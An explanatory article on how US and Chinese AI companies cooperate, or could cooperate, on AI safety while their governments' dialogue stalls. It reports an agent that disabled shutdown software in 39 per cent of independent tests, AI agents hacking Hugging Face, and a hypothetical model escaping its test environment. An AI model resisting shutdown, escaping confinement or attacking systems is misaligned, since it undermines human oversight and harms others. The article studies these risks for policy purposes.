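# Company-led cooperation on AI safety between rival countries

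## What does it mean for companies to lead when governments are blocked?

In company-led cooperation on AI safety, AI companies in rival countries share warnings, test methods, standards and research on their own initiative, because their governments have only a limited agreement on the subject or none at all. Nearly all the evidence concerns the United States and China. According to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), these two countries make the world's most powerful models, with China slightly behind at the cutting edge. Companies that build models at or near that level are called frontier developers. They include Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States and Moonshot AI in China.

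Suppose engineers at a frontier developer in California find a simple way to make their model break out of its sealed test environment, and the method doesn't depend on anything specific to that model. Developers in China then probably have the same weakness and may not know it. The two governments have no working procedure for passing the finding on. Should the company tell its Chinese competitors itself, and what could it usefully tell them?

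Something close to this has already happened. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later described the defence to the UN Security Council. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Delangue's team first tried closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The team then fought the attack with an open-weight model from China, meaning one whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run and test it.

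### Cooperation, coordination and collaboration

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses "cooperation" to cover both coordination and collaboration, though the paper notes that scholars have reached little consensus on the three terms. Coordination means that several parties acknowledge shared views, or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU reaffirmed a shared intent about the design and use of AI but undertook no joint work. Collaboration means that the parties work together towards a shared goal, as the American and British AI Safety Institutes did when they ran a joint research and testing exercise.

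Both examples come from governments, but the distinction also applies to companies. An American and a Chinese developer coordinate if each announces that it will test for the same danger before releasing a model, and they collaborate if their engineers design the test together and compare results. Companies can coordinate entirely through public statements. Collaboration requires contact between staff and usually an exchange of material, which creates most of the legal and commercial problems.

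According to Delangue, the Hugging Face team used a Chinese model that its developer had already published, so this was not cooperation between the two companies. Counting every cross-border download as cooperation would overstate how much of it there is.

One-sided sharing does not fit the definitions as well. Bucknall and colleagues count it as cooperation when the leader in a technology gives something to a rival out of self-interest. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. A first warning from the Californian developer to its Chinese competitors would be similar, since one party would be giving information to the others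 without needing a prior agreement.

### What companies hold and what they lack

The developer has the model, the logs of what it did, the test results, and the engineers who can tell a real failure from a fault in the test. A diplomat would have to ask for all of this. Companies also have reasons to deal with each other that have little to do with geopolitics. Bucknall and colleagues mention that companies may hold complementary places in a supply chain, or may want to keep their products compatible so they can stay in a foreign market. They found that academic cooperation between the two countries remained significant and that some industrial cooperation continued, while the governments did much less.

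A company has no authority over anyone else. It can warn a competitor about a flaw, but it cannot make the competitor fix it, keep the details quiet or report back. The heads of the leading American developers seem to accept this. On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Security Council for shared rules. Roytburg reports that Amodei wanted governments to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared incident reporting. But companies do not all have the same interests. Delangue told the Council that he worried more about a few companies and countries controlling AI, and Roytburg observes that a regime of extensive testing and verification suits the few firms that can afford it.

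Companies are also subject to their own governments. Export controls are laws that require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or parties, or for certain uses, and they can apply even when a company only means to help. Suspicion adds to the legal risk. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to acquire some of its abilities. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it, and China called the charge groundless. An American developer that now contacts one of those six firms is dealing with a company its own government has publicly accused.

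### How blocked are the governments?

Governments are partly blocked, and less so than a year ago. American and Chinese presidents did not take up AI at a meeting until 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping. The two governments then held a dedicated AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions, including those on AI chips. The foreign ministry's department for North America led China's delegation, instead of the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance. With that agenda and delegation, the meeting was unlikely to get as far as test results.

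In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the two leaders also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control systems. But the formal dialogue lapsed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, counts more than two years without an official round after the Geneva round.

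Donald Trump and Xi Jinping restarted the dialogue between their governments on AI in Beijing in May 2026, but the two governments described what they had agreed differently. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The official Chinese statement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), mentions neither the protocol nor non-state actors. In it, a foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the dialogue and spoke of promoting AI's development as well as improving its governance. Bessent had thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. In July, according to Quartz (2026), the two sides had still not settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss, and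 China preferred technical engagement to political talks.

The meeting took place in New York on 20 September, about eighteen weeks after the summit. Bessent told reporters that he had proposed to Vice-Premier He Lifeng a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Chinese state media reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026), and China had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The talks did not cover the chip controls, China's main grievance in Geneva.

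It accepted within the week. Trump received Xi in Washington, and late on 25 September his administration published a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it provides for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would next meet by November, and a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents (the incident channel). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) confirms that both governments announced the channel. Berkowitz could not establish which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

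The two presidents differed in public on the purpose of the talks. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later Xi, standing beside him, spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the part of the official agenda closest to developers' daily work. But the incident channel was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA (2026), the American state broadcaster, citing Reuters. Reuters' sources said that communication had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. No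 later report of the channel opening has appeared.

In the same weeks, the United States was tightening its ties with other countries. On 15 November the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, a shared security framework for AI supply chains signed by the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All ten take part in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025 with the stated aim of reducing "coercive dependencies" on suppliers. The declaration covers sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy and computer networks. The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could pose significant national security risks.

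The definition of sensitive technology includes "knowledge" alongside goods, software and components, which matters to companies because it could cover safety findings. VOA's report does not settle whether it does. Singapore, South Korea and the Gulf states are natural places to look for a go-between acceptable to both sides, but their governments have now agreed with Washington to guard such knowledge. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings. China has its own grouping, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracy.

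Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department had further restricted remote access to advanced chips. China published its account of the meeting first. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times that follows Xinhua, Xi calls for communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control. The United States had not yet published an account when Bloomberg's report appeared in The Straits Times as *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. Asked what those would be, he said that they had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru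 ochi*. In Shenzhen he also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The most specific result became public a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different commitments. No written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Xi's phrase about human control is compatible with Bessent's version but does not confirm it. On present evidence, this is an oral understanding that only one side has described. It also has little bearing on the Californian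 developer, whose problem is a flaw in a commercial model.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The known business is trade, and AsiaOne reports that the tariff cuts and the fate of the tariff truce have been left to that meeting. In July, Patrick (2026) reported in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that the United States was hollowing out the summit's own agenda. An announcement on AI is still possible, though nothing public points to one.

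### No channel, an empty channel, a closed channel

Three different situations can all pass for "blocked", and they leave a company with different work to do.

Between Geneva and September 2026 there was no dedicated channel. A company could send a warning directly to another company, through any contacts senior officials had, or through a Track II dialogue, which is an unofficial meeting of experts or companies with no power to bind governments. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of these dialogues at think tanks and universities. A company warning a rival had to decide for itself what was serious enough to pass on, and to whom.

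As of mid-November, the incident channel existed but had little content. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the content would include designated points of contact, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. The last two are partly technical, and developers could draft proposals for them without anyone's authorization, such as a common severity scale or a standard form for describing a failure. Governments could then adopt the drafts or ignore them. This work is needed because a line alone does not guarantee communication. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

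The remaining possibility is a channel that works but excludes companies. Lim and Kok name private-sector involvement as a key element missing from the American proposal. If that does not change, the Californian developer will have to report its finding to Washington. Officials there will decide whether it threatens national security and whether to tell Beijing, and officials in Beijing will decide whether to tell Chinese developers. Officials can withhold the finding at any of these steps, and they can pass on only what a company has told them. Bessent's proposal was for incidents that could affect national security, and a flaw that engineers find in a test, before it has hurt anyone, may well not qualify. An early warning between developers would do the most good for this kind of flaw, but nothing the two governments have announced clearly covers it.

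## What have American and Chinese companies done together on AI safety?

American and Chinese AI companies have made similarly worded safety promises, and a few have signed the same text. In 2024, six large companies from the two countries also announced joint security standards for language models. The rest of the cooperation has been conversation, much of it through intermediaries.

### Two sets of promises

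In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul and announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, has the full text and the names in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of the sixteen were American, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung signed from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Mistral AI from France. The only Chinese developer was Zhipu AI, now also called Z.ai.

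The text sets three outcomes. Companies should manage the risks of their frontier models effectively, be accountable for doing so, and let outsiders, including governments, see how they do it. Most of the substance concerns the first. A company decides in advance the threshold at which a severe risk would become intolerable. It assesses its models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. If a model reaches the threshold, the company follows a procedure it has already written down. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company does not develop or deploy the model. Signatories were to set this out in a published safety framework, which states which dangers a developer tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold, by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

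Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from actors it trusts, including its home government where appropriate. OpenAI and Zhipu could both fully honour the commitments and still stop at very different levels of risk. No one is responsible for checking either company.

Zhipu's signature mattered more than one name in sixteen would suggest. China did not join the governments' own statement at Seoul, as Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, point out, so a Chinese company committed itself where its government had not. (Washington has since put Zhipu on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence.)

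The organisers had wanted more Chinese companies to sign. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that they approached Chinese companies before the summit, and that the poor turnout did not necessarily mean a lack of interest. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, along with Nvidia and Magic AI (MLex, 2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI were not among the new signatories.

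By then most of China's large developers had made safety promises in China. In December 2024 seventeen companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a list of six commitments from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a Chinese industry consortium. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, a ByteDance subsidiary and DeepSeek. The English version, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest". Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed, so they have signed both texts. Moonshot AI is not among the seventeen.

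Calling either initiative company-led overstates the companies' role. Two governments ran the Seoul process. In China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the AIIA, and CAICT, a think tank under the same ministry, announced the commitments. Singer thinks this backing gives the commitments extra weight. Recommendations that AIIA working groups made in 2019 and 2020 later became a basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a Chinese company that signs may only be preparing for rules it already expects.

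Both groups of signatories promise red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker to find a model's weak points. Clause by clause, the texts compare like this (Roman numerals give the paragraph or commitment):

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Assign roles and sufficient resources; keep reviewing internal governance (VI) | Designate a leader for AI safety and set up specialist teams (I) |
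| Limits on risk | Set thresholds for intolerable severe risk, explain them and give examples (II) | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" (I) |
| Crossing a limit | Follow a set procedure; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model (IV) | Outline how the company identifies and mitigates risks (I); no promise to stop |
| Testing | Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training; consider results from outside evaluators and governments (I) | Red-team before each release or update; for large models, focus on reasoning, decision-making and use in fields such as healthcare, finance and law (II) |
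| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from outsiders and insiders (preamble, III) | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data, run penetration tests, plan the response to incidents (III, IV) |
| Open-weight releases | Nothing specific | Adopt "appropriate safety measures" (I) |
| Openness | Report publicly unless this would increase risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit; tell trusted actors more (VII) | Disclose safety measures and each model's capabilities, limitations and risks (V) |
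| Research | Study societal risks; contribute to standards and to the science of risk assessment (preamble, V) | Study risks in agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements"; publish the findings (VI) |
| Sharing with others | "Work toward information sharing", with no recipient named (preamble) | Nothing beyond publication |

The biggest difference is that the Chinese commitments contain no red lines. A Chinese signatory could probably find that a model is dangerous, take some measures, release it anyway and still have kept all six commitments, which a Seoul signatory could not do, at least if its own threshold was strict enough to catch the danger. Singer suggests that the red lines are missing because China is using AI to boost its economy and the government did not want to look as if it were clamping down on technology companies again. Language may account for some of the other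 differences. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (the system does no harm) and security (nobody can break into the system), so encryption and penetration tests fit naturally into a Chinese pledge on AI *anquan*.

Singer thinks Seoul directly inspired the Chinese text because he finds the wording so close, and in places identical. That is plausible, but some of the common ground is older than both texts. Siddiqui and colleagues went line by line through 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents collected in April 2024, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The grading involved a good deal of judgement, and the team settled disagreements through discussion without measuring how often coders agreed independently. The Chinese documents also outnumbered the American ones by about two to one. Even so, companies and officials in both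 countries seem to have been describing similar risks before anyone asked them to sign anything, though this did not lead them to agree on when to stop.

Neither text would much help the Californian developer that has a flaw to report, because no signatory has promised to warn a competitor. The Seoul signatories promised to work toward sharing information, but didn't say with whom or how soon. The Chinese signatories promised to publish their research, so if one of them found the same flaw, publication would inform the Americans but also anyone who wanted to misuse the finding.

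A revised Chinese text of July 2025 comes a little closer by adding a seventh commitment, to join international dialogues and exchange experience and best practice in identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. Members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched the revised text. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes CnAISDA as a network of existing institutions whose main function is to represent China in international conversations on AI, including with foreign AI safety institutes. It also reports that CnAISDA did not seem equipped to test frontier models itself. An American company could meet well-connected Chinese experts through CnAISDA, but it would still need a Chinese developer to check whether a flaw also exists in a Chinese model.

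Both sets of commitments have gaps, but they cover commercial models and are public, so anyone can compare them with what a company does. The American and Chinese governments had published no joint text of that kind by mid-November 2026.

### One candidate for joint work

On 6 September 2024, the Chinese companies Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu and the American companies Microsoft, Google and Meta announced a collaboration on security standards for large language models. The project is part of the World Digital Technology Academy, a Geneva-based group founded in 2023 that works under a United Nations framework. According to GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*, the project aims to reduce risks throughout the AI supply chain, for example by protecting against data leaks and model tampering.

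It is unclear whether engineers from the six companies wrote the requirements together, which would have been collaboration in the full sense. GZERO Media lists the companies but does not say who drafted the standards or what each company contributed. A company named on a standard may have written most of the text, or one of its employees may have commented on a draft. GZERO Media also does not mention any developer that applies the standards. If developers were using them, there would normally be evidence, such as a test report that cites the standard or a contract that requires it. Until such evidence appears, the announcement shows little more than that large companies in both countries were willing to appear together on a security project in 2024.

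The subject probably made it easier for the six companies to cooperate. Leaks and tampering are familiar security problems that hurt any company's customers, and a company can help write rules against them without explaining how its best model works. GZERO Media does not mention the severe risks for which Seoul signatories have to set thresholds. The six also did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, whose main business is building models.

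The project has one advantage over the official dialogue, which is that a technical standard can describe in detail how to protect a model, and companies can adopt it without waiting for their governments to agree. The academy's standards would be a useful starting point for developers who want to agree on a common test, provided that the people who build the models helped write them.

### Conversations, with and without the companies

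Scientists from the two countries talk more regularly than the companies do. They have issued joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the best-known Track II series. Siddiqui and colleagues describe the Ditchley Statement, which called for coordinated global action on AI risks, and the Beijing Statement, which set "red lines" that included AI systems replicating autonomously and deceiving regulators. The Beijing Statement could be the basis for a shared test, since a developer can try to measure whether its model can copy itself, but the scientists cannot make any company run the test.

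The most public opportunity for companies came on 23 September 2026, when the UN Security Council discussed AI and international security. *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席* (2026), by the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻, lists it as the Council's 10228th meeting. Shortly before, Reuters reported from two anonymous sources that DeepSeek would be among the companies briefing the Council. One of them said that other Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, had also been invited to make statements, that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not plan to attend, and that plans could still change (The Straits Times, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI this week, sources say*).

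Chinese state media welcomed the prospect. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, quoted Chinese experts who saw the invitation as recognition that AI governance needs all the major technology players. One of them suggested that the UN could set up public infrastructure for reporting vulnerabilities, with technical help from China and Western countries. This is close to what the Californian developer would need, but neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot AI had proposed it.

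It is doubtful that DeepSeek or Moonshot AI spoke. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* names Altman, Amodei and Delangue, executives from three AI companies, among those who briefed the Security Council. A longer summary of the company briefings, dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), covers the same three men. Neither report mentions either Chinese company. Someone from one of them may have attended, or made a statement that reporters left out. But an invitation known only from anonymous sources is not enough to count the meeting as an exchange between American and Chinese developers.

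The three executives who did speak were addressing governments. Besides the narrow agreements described earlier, Amodei asked for common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Altman said that countries which compete and do not much like each other had come together before in response to a powerful technology. Delangue wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, but he also objected to "fear-based narratives" about AI, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's warning that badly managed AI could endanger humanity. Common tests are the only one of these proposals that developers could start on by themselves, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone offered to.

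China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected a global regulatory scheme and said that bodies like the Council should concentrate on sharing best practices, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Companies could compare test methods without contradicting either speaker.

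American developers know little about what their Chinese counterparts think. Reuters observed before the meeting that the heads of China's leading developers had rarely spoken in public about AI systems deceiving people or escaping control, and had stayed largely silent as the American debate intensified in September. They may still be concerned but prefer to leave such statements to the government, or discuss the risks only in private.

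Staff at some American companies have tried to learn about China's approach to AI safety through an intermediary, the Beijing-based safety group Concordia AI. In October 2026 a Concordia AI delegation briefed technical staff and other employees on the subject at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. The group also met technology companies in New York and Washington and appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced* (Maxwell, 2026), which relays a report by Politico. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions hosted by Concordia AI.

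Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia AI's international work, said that American researchers particularly wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. They also asked whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did. Researchers in regular contact with engineers at DeepSeek or Alibaba would hardly need to ask a visiting safety group the first question.

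The account of the discussions comes from Ng and her chief executive, Brian Tse, so it is one side's version. It mentions no Chinese developer at the OpenAI briefing. Concordia AI can explain Chinese research and policy, and could perhaps introduce people to each other, but it cannot speak for a company or hand over that company's test results. It can, however, sit down with the engineers who do the work, which officials probably can't do in their own talks. The Treasury Secretary and the Vice-Premier are more likely to discuss a channel for incidents than a particular test.

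### Have the companies kept their promises?

Testing before release is a natural promise to check because both groups made it. But outsiders can see only what companies publish, and the most detailed evidence for China is a count of publications.

SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. According to The Indian Express, the firm found published model-specific safety results for 31 of the models (3.6 per cent), including nine (1.1 per cent) whose results were available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813. The other 13 presumably came with a safety statement too vague to count.

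Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models and recorded when each appeared, under what licence and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports, counting only documents that gave a figure or a substantive finding on, for instance, harmful outputs, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safeguards). A general statement that the company had evaluated the model was not enough. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and red-teaming, but such a statement would not have counted without a result for a named model.

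SemiAnalysis also did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. If a developer releases eight sizes of a model on the same day, tests only the largest thoroughly and publishes everything, the count shows one disclosure in eight releases. The rule is reasonable in part because a smaller model may behave differently, but it lowers the percentage for developers that release many variants. SemiAnalysis warned against using these figures to rank companies because companies name and divide their models differently.

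The 3.6 per cent figure therefore does not measure private testing or show that anyone broke the December 2024 commitments. Signatories promised to test models before release, but not to publish each result. The count also starts three years before they signed, and the reported figures do not separate earlier releases from later ones. Moonshot AI and StepFun were not among the original signatories. The figure seems to be stronger evidence that companies fell short on the transparency commitment, which calls on them to tell the public about a model's limitations and potential risks. If most releases since December 2024 are among the 813, signatories have probably neglected that commitment, but confirming this would require a breakdown by date.

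SemiAnalysis also reported that, however one counts variants, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for dangerous capabilities that covered cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. This is the bigger problem for cooperation, because an American developer that wants to compare its results on all three risks with those of a Chinese competitor has no published set to use and would have to ask the competitor for one.

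Chinese law gives developers little reason to change this. According to SemiAnalysis, the binding rules deal mainly with applications and their effects on users, and do not require frontier developers to assess risks based on a model's capabilities. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, recognises that models might deceive evaluators or conceal their capabilities, but it imposes no mandatory duties based on what a model can do.

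SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its count is not evidence that they do better. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or model cards for some of their major releases. But a count that went back to 2021 and included every size and version separately might well make a company like Google look bad too.

Western developers have also been slow to keep a promise. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let outsiders test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Access may have improved since. A promise to a rival country's companies would be harder to keep than this one, which involved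 handing over something specific to a friendly government with its own testing institute.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades developers from both countries by the same method. It uses American school grades, from A+ to F, and surveys the companies on topics such as whistleblowing, external testing before release and the internal use of new models. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored well above xAI, Zhipu, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Some of the five lower-scoring companies had taken promising steps, but all five still had major gaps in their risk assessment disclosures, safety frameworks and governance. The same three developers scored highest in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, with Anthropic leading in five of six domains and OpenAI in risk assessment.

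An index like this depends on what its graders think a responsible company should do, and it favors companies that publish a lot and answer surveys. xAI and Meta are American and signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, yet the graders put them in the lower group with two Chinese developers that had signed only the domestic text and one that had signed both. Nationality and signatures are therefore poor guides to how open a developer is about safety. An American company looking for a partner in China would do better to look at what each developer has published.

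In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing-based group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 third-party evaluations of agents powered by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. The Straits Times reported the results in *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems on several tests, including a blackmail scenario. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. That figure fell to 2 per cent when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun AI cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use.

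Fangcun AI received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. It used the same public interface as any customer, so an American developer could try to repeat the tests without DeepSeek's help. But neither could learn from these tests whether DeepSeek had run similar ones before releasing the model, as it had promised in December 2024 to do.

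## Which safety work can rivals share without strengthening each other?

Anyone can copy Fangcun AI's shutdown tests, and a developer that runs them learns how its model behaves without making it more capable. Other safety work is harder to share, because knowledge that makes a model safer can also make it more capable, and a test for a dangerous ability can contain dangerous information. To sort this work, Bucknall and colleagues name four risks of cooperating with a rival on technical safety research and judge how serious each one is in four areas.

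### Four ways that sharing can backfire

Joint safety research may advance the global frontier, making the world's best models more capable. Suppose the best American model scored 100 on some measure of capability and the best Chinese model scored 90. If joint research raised those scores to 110 and 100, neither country would have gained on the other, but both would have more powerful models to worry about. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a country may also object because it wanted the gain for itself, and that some projects may be too dangerous to pursue even alone.

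Sharing may also help the rival more than the developer that shares, which is mainly a concern for whoever is ahead. If the American developer explains something it already knows, the Chinese developer's score might rise from 90 to 98 while the American developer's stays at 100.

Cooperation can expose sensitive information about technology other than AI. For example, researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate what an AI-led cyberattack could do to it, and few governments would want a rival to have that knowledge. A hostile partner could also hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in jointly built software, or misuse computing power lent to it for research.

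### When safer also means more capable

A rival often gains from safety research through capability externalities, where work meant to make a model safer also makes it more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as an example.

In RLHF, a developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text. Such a model may answer a question with another question, or with an insult. The developer has the model write several answers to the same request, and people choose the answers they prefer. A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. The developer then adjusts the original model over many rounds so that its answers earn higher scores.

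A model trained on people's preferences between answers learns to refuse to help with crimes more often if people prefer answers that refuse. The same training also makes the model more useful, because people prefer answers that are correct, clear and do what the user asked. A developer therefore can't easily share the safety benefit with a rival without also helping it build a better product. The rival may not get the full safety benefit either, since models trained this way remain vulnerable to jailbreaks.

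Developers in both countries already know how to use RLHF, so there is no longer any reason to guard it. A new technique of this kind is harder to share while only one developer has it. For example, a method that kept an agent to its user's intentions through a full day's work would prevent accidents, but it would also make the agent worth a lot more money.

Testing can have a similar side effect. Bucknall and colleagues mention that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step". Testers value such elicitation techniques, which bring out a model's best performance, because a weak test could miss a dangerous ability. But the standing instructions of some reasoning models now include the same phrase, where it improves the product.

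Much safety research already crosses the border in published papers. From 2017 through 2022, the last year in the data, China was American researchers' largest foreign partner on AI safety papers, although most of the American papers had no foreign co-author. The four risks therefore matter most for work that a developer has not published.

### Sixteen judgements

Bucknall and colleagues apply the four risks to these areas:

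- Verification mechanisms are technical procedures by which one party can check another's claim about an AI system or its computing resources, such as how much computing power a training run used.
- Protocols and best practices are written procedures, including safety frameworks and rules for reporting incidents.
- Infrastructure covers the hardware and software around a model that researchers use for safety work, from computing clusters to testing programs.
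- Evaluations are methods for measuring what a model can do and how it behaves.

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Advances the rival in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a hostile partner an opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal: checking a claim about a system does not improve the system, and partners can avoid research that might | Minimal: partners can limit the checks to properties they all know about | Minimal to moderate: some hardware methods need sensitive details, though researchers are developing others that don't | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor that fakes compliance, but open-source development and rewards for finding flaws help expose it |
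| Protocols and best practices | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: partners can keep to what they all know | Minimal: they mostly use widely known material and can leave out national security | Minimal: nobody handles another party's AI system, though some have used standards to serve their own interests |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools could help capability research but are not critical to it | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use the tools for its own models, though partners may notice | Moderate: partners may have to reveal details of systems they already have | Moderate: a partner could misuse computing power or insert a backdoor |
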